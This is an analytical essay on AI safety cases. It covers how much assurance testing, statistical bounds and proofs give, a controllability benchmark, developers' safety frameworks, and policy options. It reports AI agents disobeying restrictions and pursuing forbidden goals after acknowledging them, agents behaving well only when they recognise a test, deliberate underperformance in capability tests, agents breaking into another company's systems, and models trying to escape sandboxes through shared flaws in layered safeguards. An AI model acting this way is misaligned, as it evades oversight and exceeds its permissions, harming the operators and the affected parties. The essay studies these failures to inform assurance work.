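Even a guarantee that engineers renew every hour is useful only if the people relying on it know what it covers. In aviation and nuclear power, engineers set this out in a *safety case*. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) defines a safety case as a structured, defensible argument that a system is acceptably safe to deploy in a given context.

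*Safety Cases* (Clymer, Gabrieli and colleagues, 2024) lists four arguments a developer could make for the safety of an advanced AI system: that it is unable to cause a catastrophe, that control measures are strong enough to prevent one, that it is trustworthy despite being able to cause harm, and, if AI becomes much more powerful, that credible AI advisers judge it safe. Reachability analysis can support the arguments from inability and control, because both imply that the system can't get into certain states. It gives much less support to the argument from trustworthiness, because nobody knows how to specify trustworthiness as a set of states.

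### Four grades of claim

The table gives the strongest claim that each grade of evidence supports about the payments agent, which must not send money without a person's approval.

| Evidence | Strongest wording it permits |
|---|---|
| Proof about the system itself | "No input can make the payment software send a transfer that has no approval record." |
| Proof relative to a world model | "As long as only managers can create approval records, no transfer goes out without a manager's approval." |
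| Statistical bound | "With 95% confidence, the agent requests an unapproved transfer in no more than 0.03% of tasks drawn at random from this year's." |
| Tests only | "The agent requested no unapproved transfers in the 10,000 tasks that our testers chose." |

If a thief steals a manager's password, the claim about the payment software is still true, but the claim about managers no longer applies. Even the claim about the software assumes that the verifier has no bugs and that the chip executes instructions correctly. The two proofs are about the software around the agent. The other two claims are about the agent itself, and they are not proofs because nobody can yet prove anything comparable about a large language model.

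A statistical bound on the failure rate requires test tasks drawn at random from a stated distribution. Testers who choose the hardest tasks they can think of may find more failures, but if they find none, they can't calculate a failure rate for ordinary use.

A higher grade means that the evidence is stronger, not that the claim matters more. A proof that an image classifier gives an image the same label when each colour value changes by one step is stronger evidence than any test of a chatbot, but a hospital that wants a chatbot to advise patients would learn more from the test.

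In *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, Dalrymple and colleagues rank verifiers similarly, from those that give no quantitative guarantee, through testing, up to formal proof. They grade world models and specifications separately. The table includes the world model in the claim because a flawless proof about an inaccurate model would rank highest on their verifier scale but could still leave the bank unprotected.

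### What 10,000 clean runs can support

Suppose a developer tests an agent on n independent tasks, drawn at random from those it will face in use, and the agent never fails. If its true failure rate is p, the chance of n clean runs is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper confidence bound on p is the value at which this chance falls to 5%. For small p, (1 − p)ⁿ is close to e^(−pn), and e⁻³ is about 0.05, so the bound is about 3/n. For 10,000 clean runs, the bound is about 0.0003, or one failure in about 3,300 tasks.

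The developer therefore can't claim a failure rate of one in a million. That would take about 3 million runs with no failures, or about 4.7 million with one failure. An agent that fails on average once in 10,000 tasks, a hundred times the claimed rate, would still have a 37% chance of completing all 10,000 runs without a failure.

The bound is weaker still if the tests are shorter than the real work. Suppose each test covers a single step and a real task takes 1,000 steps. The tests can't exclude a failure rate of 0.0003 per step, which gives a 26% chance of at least one failure per task. The true figure could be higher if early mistakes make later ones more likely. Testing whole tasks avoids this problem but takes much longer, since 3 million eight-hour tasks would take about 2,700 years to run one after another. A developer can run thousands of copies at once, but they have to be independent,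 so the roughly 1,200 agents that METR found communicating with one another would not have counted as 1,200 separate trials.

Random testing can also miss failures with rare triggers. Suppose the agent skips the approval step whenever the approval server is down, which affects one task in 100,000. A random sample of 10,000 tasks has a 90% chance of including no such case. The bound is still correct for the average task, but during an outage the agent fails every time.

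If a system can recognise tests, the developer may not know what the clean runs measure, because developers usually don't know how many tests the system recognised. Suppose an agent always behaves well when it recognises a test, and it recognises 99% of them. Only about 100 of the 10,000 runs then show how it behaves when it doesn't recognise a test, and the bound on how often it misbehaves in those cases rises from 0.03% to 3%. If the agent recognises every test, the runs give no bound on how often it misbehaves in use.

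### Measuring whether agents obey

Li, Feng and Sun (2026), in *Position*, argue that AI safety needs "controllability", meaning that people with the right authority can reliably halt, override, redirect or constrain a deployed system. They use the word in its everyday sense rather than Kalman's technical one. In their view, alignment training makes good behaviour more likely but does not ensure that anyone can stop an agent when it behaves badly.

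ControlBench, a set of 900 tasks, is used to measure this. The tasks are divided equally among six categories, such as evading permission checks and gathering information about internal systems. Each task has an objective, a restriction, a forbidden behaviour and a criterion for judging whether the agent did it anyway. Language models generated candidate tasks using known jailbreak techniques, and people selected and revised the final set.

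Li and colleagues gave the tasks to OpenClaw, an open-source agent program, running on OpenAI's GPT-5.2. The agent worked in an isolated container that held fake passwords, and it could edit files, run commands and use the web. Another model, Gemini 3 Flash Preview, read the record of each session and judged what the agent had done. A session that ended in a refusal could still count as a failure, for instance if the agent had already opened a file of passwords.

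The agent failed to yield in 63% of the tasks. Adding publicly available safety instructions, called skills, reduced this to 58%, and a system that automatically selects and refines skills reduced it to 59%. For gathering internal information, the failure rate was 93% without skills and at least 90% with them. In many failures, the agent acknowledged the restriction or added a warning, then pursued the forbidden goal another way.

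The small improvements are hard to interpret. The agent without skills had 15 minutes per session and up to eight retries, while the other two had 10 minutes and five retries, so some of the drop may come from having less time to do harm. Some restrictions were also only implicit, so the score partly measures whether the agent refuses harmful requests rather than whether it stops when told to.

These rates describe one agent on one list of tasks. They prove that this agent can disobey, since one failure is enough to show that, but a perfect score would not have proved that it always obeys. With no failures in 900 tasks, the 3/n rule would still allow a failure rate of up to 0.33%. Even that limit would apply only to tasks drawn at random from the same source, and people picked these tasks by hand.

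A proof would cover the mechanism that stops the agent. An operator could verify, for example, that once she presses a button, the computer runs no further commands from the agent. That would hold whatever the agent had planned, but it would not undo anything the agent had already done or stop a copy running elsewhere. The skills in the experiment were mostly written instructions, which an agent can ignore, so the results are good evidence against relying on instructions but not against barriers the agent can't get around. Li and colleagues propose such a barrier, a control layer that every tool call must pass through, but they have not built a complete version.

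### What developers claim

In 2024, Anthropic sketched a possible safety case for a model whose developers could not rule out that it could cause a catastrophe or that it was deliberately underperforming in tests of its abilities. Anthropic considered a mathematical guarantee of real-world safety probably infeasible and said a safety case should ideally bound the probability of a catastrophe. A useful bound would be hard to get from testing alone. Even if a catastrophe could safely occur in a test, the 3/n rule would require millions of runs, and those runs would be uninformative if the model underperformed on purpose.

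OpenAI strengthened its safeguards after its agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, in July 2026. Its *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* (September 2026) argues that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before they continue any frontier reinforcement learning run. It calls full safety cases an "aspirational north star" and doubts that they can soon be as rigorous as those for aviation or nuclear power, because of the "emergent complexity" at each new level of capability. OpenAI's reason is much the same as that of researchers who compare AI systems with cities and markets, but the company concludes only that rigour will be difficult.

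OpenAI's guidelines cover alignment training, containment and monitoring, but only during reinforcement learning, not after deployment, according to The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer*. They recommend tracking whether models recognise tests, with thresholds that can block a run, and keeping unalterable records of agents' activity. According to 卜's *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*, a Chinese news report, a second team member must also look for gaps in the safety argument and write a dissenting report. Any senior reviewer can then veto the run. If nobody acknowledges a priority alert in time, the run stops automatically.

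None of these measures is a controllability or reachability analysis. Engineers could probably verify the automatic stop, because it takes little code to halt a run when a timer expires. But the stop works only if the monitor raises an alert, and engineers have to judge the monitor by testing it.

OpenAI's containment measures come closer to reachability analysis. OpenAI says in *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) that it can't yet fully rely on alignment to prevent harm, so it considers it responsible to train frontier models without live internet access. It surrounds the models with sandboxes, virtual machines and network barriers. Whether a model can get from inside these barriers to the internet is a reachability question, which OpenAI investigates by having teams of its strongest models try to escape. Failed attempts can't prove that no route exists. Verified software such as seL4 could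 support a proof about part of the barrier, though the model inside would remain unverified.

### What laws and standards ask for

The main laws on frontier AI require developers to assess and manage risks, but not to prove that their systems are safe. The European Union's AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to evaluate them, including by adversarial testing, and to reduce serious risks. In May 2026, OpenAI published a governance framework that describes how it assesses risks under this law and California's frontier AI law. The framework draws on ISO 42001, an international standard for how organisations manage AI. Neither law requires a controllability or reachability analysis, nor does the standard.

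In *The AI policy window is open. We need to act*, Lehane (2026) sets out OpenAI's call for mandatory national requirements in the United States, with common tests, independent assessments and incident reports. OpenAI also supports four California bills, including one on designating organisations that could assess AI risks and another on the independence of AI auditors. Lehane does not call for formal verification. An independent auditor can check whether a developer ran its tests honestly, but can't turn the results into a proof of safety.

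Some standards outside AI require formal evidence. The highest assurance level in the Common Criteria, an international standard for the security of computer products, requires a formally verified design. A regulator could set a similar requirement for the barriers around an AI system without waiting for anyone to verify the model.

### Three policies without a proof

People who agree that nobody can currently prove a frontier model safe still disagree about what to do. Yampolskiy's argument supports not building AGI, because he puts the burden of proof on developers and considers merely safer AI inadequate when the risk is human extinction. Critics can reply that regulators allow airliners to fly without proof that they will never crash. But engineers made airliners safer by studying crashes, which nobody could do after an extinction.

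The impossibility theorems don't settle this dispute, because they leave open whether someone could prove a particular AGI safe. No such proof exists today, which is a reason to wait, but that doesn't show that people should never build AGI. A developer that waits alone also puts itself at a disadvantage. InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026), a Greek news report, describes how OpenAI paused work on its most capable models despite the competitive disadvantage, without knowing whether other developers applied comparable standards. Anthropic delayed the initial training of new models by six weeks.

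OpenAI's approach is to keep using several layers of safeguards, so that if one fails, others can prevent harm. Haider similarly advises spending money on detecting and correcting bad behaviour. Developers can use these methods on today's systems and improve them after each incident.

How much protection the layers give depends on whether they fail independently. If each of four layers misses one attack in 100 and their failures are unrelated, one attack in 100 million gets through. But if one attack in 1,000 exploits a flaw that all four share, such as a bug in the operating system they run on, about one in 1,000 gets through. A capable AI trying to escape would look for such a flaw. Proofs could help by showing that one layer still works when another has failed.

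Tegmark and Omohundro conclude that powerful AI should act on the world only through systems that people can prove safe. Melo and colleagues go further and propose building the AI itself from proven parts. Both proposals offer stronger evidence than tests, but they require developers to give up abilities that nobody can specify precisely, including much of what makes a chatbot useful. Critics object that supporters cite the dangers of general AI to show that guarantees are important, but cite closed, well-understood domains to show that they are feasible. Supporters can fairly answer that a verified gatekeeper on a power grid is worth having even if it does nothing about manipulation, though it would not show that the AGI behind it is safe in general.

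In *People must remain in control of the future*, published in November 2026, OpenAI's leaders Sam Altman and Greg Brockman call for limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. They want developers to show that they have adequate safeguards before a model crosses each agreed threshold, as InfoCom reports. This proposal makes the choice of evidence more urgent. Developers could pass with today's methods if a record of clean tests is enough, but the rule would amount to a ban if they had to prove that the model itself never causes serious harm, because none of them could do so.

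Regulators could require proofs for barriers with precise specifications, such as network isolation, and statistical bounds on the model's behaviour on stated tasks. Developers would have to list the harms that neither kind of evidence covers, and regulators would have to decide whether the remaining risk is acceptable.

OpenAI would measure capability partly by *perplexity*, which is based on how well a model predicts the next words of a text. Perplexity doesn't show which harmful states a model can reach. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, also accepts that perplexity scores are hard to compare between developers and don't reflect improvements from step-by-step reasoning. For the first threshold, OpenAI wants the safety criteria to focus on how well people can monitor the models. It has found that monitoring becomes harder as the models become more capable. It has not said how anyone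 would enforce the limits.
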